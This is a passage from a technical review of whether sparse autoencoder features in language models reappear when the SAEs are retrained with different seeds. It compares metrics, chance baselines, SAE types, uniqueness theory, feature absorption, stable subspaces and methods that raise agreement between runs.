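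Selecting latents for stability makes this worse. If each of an SAE's 32,768 latents had a true reappearance rate of 0.63, about 800 would still reappear eight times out of eight by luck, and anyone looking for "perfectly stable" latents would pick those.

A feature that reappears in every rerun needs 72 reruns to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.95. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 SAEs in its main experiment, which gives 95 comparisons for each latent. A latent that reappeared in all 95 would have a lower end of 0.96. Few projects can do that many runs on a large model.

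An average over a whole dictionary needs fewer runs. Song and colleagues found that two or three were enough for a stable estimate of mean PW-MCC. The number of comparisons can still overstate the evidence, because nine SAEs form 36 pairs but come from only nine independent runs, and one odd run affects eight of the pairs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats statistics from pairs of seeds as dependent.

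### What chance alone produces

Two dictionaries of random directions score above zero because matching picks the largest of many similarities. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, and the largest of *n* such similarities averages at most √(2 ln n / d). For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.16. The chance level rises with dictionary size and falls as the model gets wider, so raw averages from different models aren't directly comparable.

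In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives a more exact baseline for the mean maximum cosine similarity between random dictionaries. It came within 0.03% of measured values in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs eventually reached an average of 0.73, or 2.44 times the baseline of about 0.30.

In spaces with very few dimensions, chance can account for most of a score. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and L1 SAEs scored 0.63 when their features were matched one-to-one with the true features. But the nearest of 16 random directions to a true feature typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers this chance level somewhat, but the L1 result may still be little better than random.

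Matches counted at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 are much less likely to be due to chance in wide models. In 768 dimensions, 0.7 is about 19 times the typical size of the similarity between two random directions, so random directions will practically never pass the threshold.

Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two SAEs could agree partly because both follow this pattern. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this with SAEs trained on random vectors that have the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Across two settings, only one of 5,120 latents matched into these SAEs passed the test of matching effects. Peng and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Across different training sets,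 a median of 1% of these directions matched at 0.7, far fewer than for SAEs. Training SAEs on an untrained model provides another baseline, which tests whether agreement depends on anything the model has learned.

Training procedures can also temporarily inflate agreement between runs, so a high score partway through training can be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, the average similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at the tenth pass through the data, then fell below that of the comparison runs.

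### Averages and shared seeds

Paulo and Belrose found that matched latents form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. The mean similarity falls between the clusters and may describe hardly any pair. For example, the mean is 0.60 if half the pairs score 0.95 and half score 0.25, and also if every pair scores 0.60. At a threshold of 0.7, half the features count as shared in the first case and none in the second.

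Small groups barely affect an average. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, the rarest 127 of about 16,000 latents had a mean similarity of 0.51. If those 127 had scored zero, the overall mean would have dropped by only 0.004. Rare features may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for, so a histogram or separate averages for rare and common latents are more informative than one overall mean.

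Comparing SAEs that started from the same seed is the most basic error. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used these SAEs to match features between adjacent layers, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed.

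Two SAEs with the same shape and starting weights have a similarity of 1 before training. If the latents don't move far from their starting points, some of that agreement will survive regardless of what the model represents. Latents that die early are a particular risk because they may barely move and then count as perfect matches. With different seeds, dead latents would lower the score instead. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out collapsed latents by requiring a cosine similarity above 0.1 between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

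The latents' index numbers can help detect whether two SAEs shared a seed, though they are useless for finding matches. Randomly reordering a list leaves an average of one item in its original place, however long the list is. If two SAEs are supposedly independent but hundreds of latents in one match the latent with the same number in the other, the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

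## How much of an SAE reappears when it is retrained

The simplest retraining test changes only the SAE's seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose ran this test on Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the model's sixth MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. Under the paper's strict matching rule, they shared 42% of their features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times as large, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, gives 53% for the Pythia SAEs, but the conference paper's 42% supersedes it.

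Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a match in each other SAE, only about 1% would have been unmatched. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every SAE and others in hardly any. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never have a match, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

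The 96 SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* show the same split in GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and 10% in at most 5%.

Many of the latents that don't reappear still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose generated labels for the latents in two of their Pythia SAEs and gave each label a detection score, on which guessing would get 0.5. The average was 0.72, and half of the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, and its vague label about characters inside longer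 words scored 0.56.

They chose such pairs for their contrast, and individual detection scores are noisy, so the examples probably exaggerate the difference. The broader pattern is based on thousands of latents, and it means that a single SAE leaves out interpretable features.

### Width, sparsity and location

Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction on Pythia-160M fell steadily as the SAEs got wider. The EleutherAI post also reports a more lenient count, which drops the 0.7 threshold and treats a latent as shared whenever the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent. By that count, more than 30% of features still differed at 131,000 latents. The researchers did not test larger SAEs because the matching took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

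Paulo and Belrose cite two earlier papers for a higher rate on GPT-2, where more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds. One is Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, whose dictionaries included some with only 768 and 1,536 latents. The other is Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Both used L1 SAEs and smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did, so we can't tell from their results whether the size or the sparsity rule explains the higher rate.

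A much smaller dictionary agrees about as well across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 latents, trained with five seeds. On average, 93% of the latents (14 of 15) matched at a threshold of 0.7.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues also found that how closely SAEs trained with different seeds agree depends on what they have to reproduce. Ordinary SAEs, which reconstruct activations at one layer, learned similar features across seeds. SAEs that only had to preserve the model's final output learned quite different features from one seed to another, but the features became similar again when the SAEs also had to reproduce activations at later layers. Apparently, many different dictionaries can preserve the same output, so a feature can help preserve it without being unique.

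In TopK SAEs, agreement also falls as *k* rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of *k* on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs had a decoder column with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. Dead latents explain part of the drop, since 69% of the latents at *k* = 256 never fired. But among those that did fire, only about 16% were stable.

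*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that raising *k* from 32 to 80 on GPT-2 improved reconstruction but made a smaller share of latents reappear consistently. The explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE captures) rose from 0.86 to 0.90, while the share of latents that returned in at least 95% of runs fell from 62% to 50%.

Overlap varies less regularly with where in the model the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and less in the early layers and the last one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that instability generally decreased with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but some Pythia settings did not follow this trend. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but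 not in Pythia.

Most of these figures may somewhat overstate what fully independent runs would share. Paulo and Belrose fed their SAEs the data in one fixed order, and the 96 SAEs on GPT-2 were trained that way too. Lim and colleagues also used a fixed order, and warn that sharing one probably makes dictionaries easier to match.

### Training after the loss has flattened

An SAE's reconstruction error, which researchers often use to judge whether it has trained long enough, can settle long before its dictionary does. Liu followed TopK SAEs on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. Around that point, SAEs trained from different seeds were no more alike than random dictionaries. Their similarity rose for more than 1,000 further passes and levelled off at 0.73.

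The number of passes probably doesn't apply to language models, whose SAEs are usually trained with one or a few passes over a huge body of text. But Liu reports the same separation in three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the largest model, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training, and an apparent limit on the size of a reproducible dictionary disappeared.

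Even 4.7 times chance is an average similarity of at most about 0.63. The model's activations have 1,024 dimensions, and the largest dictionary was ten times their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use. It therefore had at most about 10,000 latents, and for that size chance gives an average similarity of no more than 0.13. Longer training made the dictionaries much more alike, but they still differed.

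Experiments that count latents show a similar pattern. Lim and colleagues compared stable latents, which had a match in both other SAEs, with latents that had a match in neither, and left out the rest. At *k* = 64, stable latents made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. At *k* = 256, their share stayed near zero throughout.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* extends SAE training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens. The fraction of latents that almost never reappear fell early, then levelled off at about 8%. The fraction that almost always reappear was still growing, but more and more slowly. Stopping early can therefore make an SAE look less reproducible than it would become, but in this setting more training did not eliminate the latents that appear in only one run. A short run is also unlikely to explain the 42% on Pythia-160M, since those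 SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens.

### TopK SAEs with high consistency

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M after layer 8, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds per configuration. For each type, they tried a range of sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. TopK scored highest, at 0.82. It also scored highest, at 0.79, when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and two seeds.

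Most of the matched latents on Pythia also seem to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues compared labels in five similarity groups, and the top group, where the labels were most alike, contained 13,640 of the 16,383 pairs. In one of its pairs, both latents fired on the word "births" in the category tags of Wikipedia pages. In the group just below, a latent for diseases such as cancer was paired with one for important terms in scientific research, and their labels were rated 5 out of 10 for similarity. Pairs like this still add a moderate amount to the PW-MCC, although few people would say the two latents are the same feature.

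L1 SAEs came last on both models, which is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for L1 SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and L1 SAEs did better in the GPT-2 experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* too. The table also includes BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

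| SAE type | Pythia-160M, PW-MCC (Song and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, PW-MCC (Song and colleagues) | GPT-2, share of latents that return in at least 95% of runs (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

The SAEs in the GPT-2 column have roughly 60 active latents per token. In the Pythia and Gemma columns, each type of SAE is shown at its own most consistent setting.

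### Where the results conflict

There are separate disagreements about how reproducible TopK SAEs are and whether L1 SAEs are more or less reproducible than TopK SAEs.

Much of the apparent gap between 42% and 0.82 arises because the first is a share of latents and the second is an average similarity. The average that Song and colleagues report, together with the sizes of their five groups, implies that between about 54% and 83% of their pairs had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, Lim and colleagues report an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.80, with 67% of latents having a match in both other SAEs. So a fairer comparison is between 42% and roughly two-thirds.

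The stricter rule for shared features, which also checks the encoder, must explain some of the remaining difference, but it can't easily explain all of it. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared probably did agree less. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the rest had 0.33, so the overall average must be below 0.72. That is well below the PW-MCC of 0.82, although the measures aren't exactly comparable because Paulo and Belrose's figures average the encoder and decoder.

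Width is one likely reason for the gap, because Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries were twice as large as those of Song and colleagues. The value of *k* may be another, since Song and colleagues got their best TopK result on Pythia at *k* = 20, the lowest value they tried. The two groups also trained on different activations, one on the output of an MLP and the other on the residual stream. Training length, however, makes the gap more puzzling, because Paulo and Belrose trained for 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased agreement.

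The results on larger models are further apart. The Gemma SAEs had an average similarity of 0.79, while Paulo and Belrose report a shared fraction of 30%. Accounting for the different measures would narrow this gap. The Gemma SAEs had about 28 latents per activation dimension, and Paulo and Belrose give a ratio of 36 for theirs, including those on Llama, so the difference in relative width is too small to explain much of the rest. The experiments also differ in model, site and total number of latents, so we can't tell from them which of these is responsible.

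Most of the obvious explanations for the conflicting rankings of L1 and TopK fail. A check on the encoder can't be the cause, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares only decoder directions and still puts L1 well ahead. The cutoff of 0.7 can't be the cause either, since L1 stayed ahead at every threshold tested there. An average reflects the shares above every possible threshold, so it would be surprising if averaging the same similarities reversed the order. Dictionary size and site don't explain the conflict either, because the GPT-2 SAEs had 16,384 latents and used the residual stream after layer 7, almost exactly the setup on Pythia-160M. Both models also have 768-dimensional activations.

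Dead latents are a more plausible explanation for the lower score. Song and colleagues found many more latents that rarely or never fired in their L1 SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, and the L1 similarity scores had a peak at zero. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained with an extra loss term that helps revive dead latents. But dead latents alone could lower a score from 0.82 to 0.47 only if about half the dictionary were dead.

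The sparsity settings may also have put L1 at a disadvantage on Pythia. The most consistent L1 SAE there used the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so a stronger one might have done better. On Gemma, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, but L1 still came last.

The choice of language model could matter too. The results that favour L1 come from GPT-2, and those that favour TopK come from Pythia and Gemma. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, so the model, or a setting that suits one model better than another, can considerably change how the SAE types rank. The training code could also matter, because Paulo and Belrose used the sparsify library while Song and colleagues built on dictionary_learning. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to train L1 and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia with the same code, and report the results with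 and without dead latents.

Neither TopK nor a sparsity penalty is more reproducible in general. Which one does better varies even on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features. In a small test by Song and colleagues, TopK recovered those features far better than an L1 penalty did. *Beyond SAEs* describes a larger test in 768 dimensions. With about 3,000 features, both types of SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98. With about 6,000, the SAE with a sparsity penalty scored 0.97 and TopK scored 0.81.

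Where L1 is more stable, it also reconstructs less accurately. On GPT-2, the L1 SAE with 62 active latents per token had an explained variance of 0.83, against 0.89 for TopK with 64. L1's stability advantage doesn't depend entirely on worse reconstruction, however. At nearly equal reconstruction, 76% of L1 latents returned in at least 95% of runs, compared with 62% for TopK, but L1 needed 91 active latents per token to reach that level of reconstruction, while TopK needed only 32.

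### A choice of description or a training problem

Paulo and Belrose believe an SAE is only one of several useful ways to divide up the activations. On this view, retraining produces a different dictionary because the model doesn't determine a unique one. The unmatched latents with clear labels fit this view well, as does the fall in agreement as SAEs get wider. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", whereas one might expect larger SAEs to agree more if they were approaching a fixed list of features.

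Song and colleagues attribute low agreement largely to how people design and train SAEs. Their view is supported by the findings that longer training and a smaller *k* both increase agreement, and that a fairly wide dictionary, with 65,536 latents on Gemma, can still be consistent. *Beyond SAEs* adds further support. Its method works out the latent activations separately for each input instead of using a learned encoder. Across four settings in vision and language, this improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% over the average of six existing types of SAE. Such gains from a better procedure would be less likely if the model did not constrain the choice of dictionary at all.

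However, agreement could come from a bias the SAEs share, and low agreement doesn't prove that no right dictionary exists. Peng and colleagues show mathematically that a model could have a unique set of basic features even if SAEs of limited size recover only some of them. In their theory, an SAE too small for the full set should learn the features most prevalent in its training data, so larger SAEs would add rarer features, which may be harder to find reliably.

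The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. About half of the latents in a TopK dictionary trained on GPT-2 reappeared in almost every retraining, which would be hard to explain if the division into features were entirely arbitrary. Training and design clearly affect much of the rest. But about 8% of latents still had almost no counterparts after 10 billion tokens, and Paulo and Belrose found the lowest agreement, 30%, with the largest model and widest dictionary they tested. Raising that figure substantially without shrinking the dictionary or worsening its reconstruction would greatly strengthen the case that the problem is purely technical.

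## Why runs disagree, and what makes them agree

### When only one dictionary fits

Whether retraining should recover the same dictionary every time is partly a mathematical question. Suppose every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most *k* columns of a dictionary *A*. Could a different dictionary of the same size produce the same vectors, also using at most *k* columns for each?

The answer depends on the spark condition, which a dictionary meets at level *k* if no vector can be built in more than one way from *k* or fewer columns. Equivalently, every set of 2*k* columns must be linearly independent, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others. The dictionary with nine latents for colored shapes meets the condition for *k* = 1 but fails it for *k* = 2, because "red circle" plus "blue square" gives the same vector as "red square" plus "blue circle". The six separate color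 and shape directions are perpendicular, so they meet it for any *k*.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that if *A* meets the spark condition and the data contain enough different combinations of its columns, any dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with at most *k* columns per vector must be *A* with its columns reordered and rescaled. The proof is a counting argument. Each set of *k* columns spans a *k*-dimensional subspace, and the data include many vectors from every such subspace. Another dictionary has only a limited number of sets of *k* columns, so at least *k* vectors from any given subspace must use the same set, and that set must then span the same subspace. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections fix the individual columns.

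Song and colleagues apply this theorem to TopK SAEs. Their version requires both dictionaries to meet the spark condition, whereas the original requires only one to meet it. They also prove that an SAE meets the condition if its encoder can recover every *k*-sparse code from the decoder's output. The encoder couldn't do this if two codes produced the same vector, because it returns only one code for each vector.

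The proof uses *k* × (*n* choose *k*)² examples, where *n* is the number of columns. With 16 columns and *k* = 3, there are 560 possible sets of three, so the proof needs 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues' synthetic test used the same values of *n* and *k* but only 50,000 samples, and TopK SAEs still scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features, against 0.63 for L1. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the dictionary may still be unique with fewer examples than the proof needs.

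Hillar and Sommer also give a much smaller requirement for random data. If one accepts a probability β that uniqueness fails, (*k* + 1)/β times (*n* choose *k*) samples are enough. For the synthetic test, this comes to 44,800 samples at 95% confidence, fewer than the 50,000 used. The proof doesn't match the test exactly, because it assumes feature strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while Song and colleagues drew theirs from a normal distribution.

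Even this smaller requirement is far more samples than anyone could collect from a language model. The most consistent TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, for which the formula gives more than 10⁶⁷ samples, and they trained it on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately, and nobody knows the true number of features or how many are active at once. The theorem shows that a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can be unique, but it doesn't predict that two SAEs trained on a language model will agree. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real models as empirical evidence of consistency, not as a guarantee.

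Uniqueness also does not ensure that training finds the right dictionary. In the synthetic test, the L1 SAEs' similarity to the true features peaked at 0.72, then fell to 0.63 with further training.

The spark condition also limits *k*. In *d* dimensions, any *d* + 1 columns are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with more columns than dimensions can't meet the condition once *k* exceeds *d*/2. Lim and colleagues used 512-dimensional activations, for which the limit is 256. Their share of stable latents fell from 56% at *k* = 128 to 3% at *k* = 256. The drop may have occurred at the limit by coincidence, since most latents were dead at *k* = 256 and the theorem doesn't cover how agreement should decline.

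### Too many latents or too few

In the synthetic test above, the SAE had the same number of latents as true features. Song and colleagues also tested unequal numbers, this time with *k* = 8.

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row shows that when there are more latents than true features, two runs can both recover the features and still have different dictionaries. With a tenth as many latents as features, both scores were low because every run had too few latents to represent most of the features. The two rows use different sets of true features, so they don't show whether too many latents or too few is worse.

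The 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks. A follow-up in 20 dimensions, with the same numbers of features and latents, found a similarity to the true features of about 0.74. Chance alone would give about 0.67, which is the typical similarity between a random direction in 20 dimensions and the nearest of 800 others.

Both mismatches can occur in one SAE, because some topics are much more common than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups with very different frequencies and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents assigned to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34, so a group that was twice as common got about 2.5 times as many latents. Common groups may therefore get more latents than they need while rare groups get too few.

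On Pythia-160M, the shortage seems to matter more. The average similarity of matched latents rose steadily with how often they fired, from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. If surplus latents for common features were the main problem, the latents that fired most often should have agreed less well.

### Splitting and absorption

Adding latents also changes which features an SAE learns. Several narrow latents often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

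In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al. (2024) found a similar split in Gemma Scope, where one latent fired on words starting with lowercase "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless, since the two latents together still cover the letter. They describe feature absorption as a more troublesome kind of splitting, in which a latent appears to track a general feature but doesn't fire on some examples of it. A more specific latent fires instead and supplies the general feature's direction as well as its own.

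Sparsity favors this, just as it favors nine colored-shape latents over six. If the "short" latent points along the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions, it can reproduce the vector for "short" by itself, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the L1 penalty is lower. With TopK, this frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

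They then examined an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A latent for "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, but it fired strongly enough to contribute about as much in that direction as the general latent usually does. Deleting the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but deleting it after removing its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

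Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

Absorption may not make two runs disagree. It lowers the loss, so both runs may learn a "starts with S" latent with the same exceptions. If the exceptions differ, comparing decoder directions may miss the difference. In the simulation, the general latent's decoder matched the true feature perfectly, and the exceptions appeared only in its encoder. Two such latents would have a decoder similarity of 1 even if they failed to fire on different words.

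### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines what larger dictionaries add. The researchers trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an inserted latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

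The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text where this latent fired. The larger SAE's error rose half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

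Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Some of their latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents could be broken down, the researchers trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder columns of another SAE instead of a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 columns. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words beginning with a capital "E".

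The researchers tested whether these breakdowns made sense by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asking it to pick the original latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing each part with its closest match from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

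This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs can be broken into parts, but it doesn't establish that those parts are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein that the list of parts leaves out. A meta-SAE with a different size or sparsity level might also divide the latents differently.

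These experiments compare SAEs of different sizes rather than different seeds, but they may still help explain why Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between wider SAEs. A wide SAE has room for many combined features, and two runs may learn different combinations.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

A latent that doesn't reappear after retraining may be missing altogether, or other latents may cover the same part of activation space in a different way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 to distinguish these possibilities. It calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

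Stable latents contribute more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Deleting random groups of stable latents damaged both far more than deleting groups of unstable latents four times as large. The lower firing rate of unstable latents can't explain the difference. They fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger unstable groups should have fired more in total.

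Stable and unstable latents also tend to have different labels. Many unstable latents responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy, though the test had just 100 labels.

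But the unstable latents do have some structure. In each run, they were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of about 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81%. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated those in other runs well. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of a vector's squared length on average. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE worked about as well on another SAE with a different seed, which is harder to attribute to chance.

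The same pattern appeared in synthetic 32-dimensional data with 80 ordinary features in random directions and 20 features whose directions all lay in one plane. After retraining, the ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition explains this difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different sets of them can produce the same vector. The data can therefore determine the plane without determining the 20 directions within it.

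On this account, we could say that GPT-2 reserves a region of its activation space for certain spelling patterns, but not that any particular latent in that region is a natural unit. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

### Predicting stability from one run

Measuring a latent's stability directly requires training several SAEs, but Lim and colleagues found that they could predict much of it from a single SAE. They computed six statistics for each latent, including how often and how strongly it fires and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. The most informative was "neighbour crowding", a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

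At *k* = 64, a simple classifier using all six statistics reached an AUROC of 0.869. This means it scores a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610. The test left out latents that matched in only one of the two other SAEs. These are probably the hardest to classify, so the AUROC for a whole dictionary would likely be lower.

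The direction of the effect surprised the researchers. They expected isolated directions to be the easiest to find again, but latents in crowded regions were more stable. An obvious worry is that a latent in a crowded region simply has more chances to pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbour. Two checks count against this:

- When the researchers rotated the second dictionary at random, which preserved its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted which latents had the best matches.
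- Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03.

Crowded latents are stable, while unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions. These findings are compatible because 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is still about 460, which leaves plenty of room for latents to be far apart.

Nobody has yet shown why latents in crowded regions are more stable. Lim and colleagues suggest that these regions may hold important concepts that every run must represent, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights.

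The classifier carried over well from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, where it scored 0.846, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on the larger model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, which raised the score to 0.772. Someone with a single SAE could use this method to decide which latents to check first, but they would still need a few extra runs to confirm that it works on a new kind of model.

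### Ways to raise agreement

The simplest remedy is to train for longer, which only requires more compute but did not remove all the unstable latents on GPT-2. Changing the type of SAE or the number of active latents can reduce their share further, but usually makes reconstruction worse. The next table shows results from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for SAEs trained on GPT-2 with 1 billion tokens. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations well at several values of *k* at once.

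| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% |

JumpReLU and HierarchicalTopK look like good choices here, since they remove about two-thirds of the unstable latents with a small loss of accuracy. Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and agreement in their experiments, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the model and training setup.

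Another approach is to build agreement into the training objective. Mutual feature regularisation, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, forces the features of different SAEs to align. Archetypal SAEs, from Fel and colleagues (2025), tie each decoder column to "archetypes", reference points derived from the training data. Song and colleagues note that such a constraint may limit what the dictionary can represent. Fel and colleagues developed the method for vision models, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that it didn't achieve competitive reconstruction on text.

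Changing how training measures error can help too. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions along which activations vary only slightly, and the unstable latents may lie in those directions. Giving those directions more weight reduced instability on GPT-2 but made reconstruction substantially worse.

Other recent methods aim to remove particular sources of ambiguity. Wang and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and train progressively longer sections of the list to reconstruct the activation, so that latents can't freely swap places. Chen and colleagues assign latents to groups and adjust the latents' biases so that each group fires at a set frequency. Cho and colleagues train the SAE on text generated by the model itself, on the grounds that outside text may be unlike anything the model learned from.

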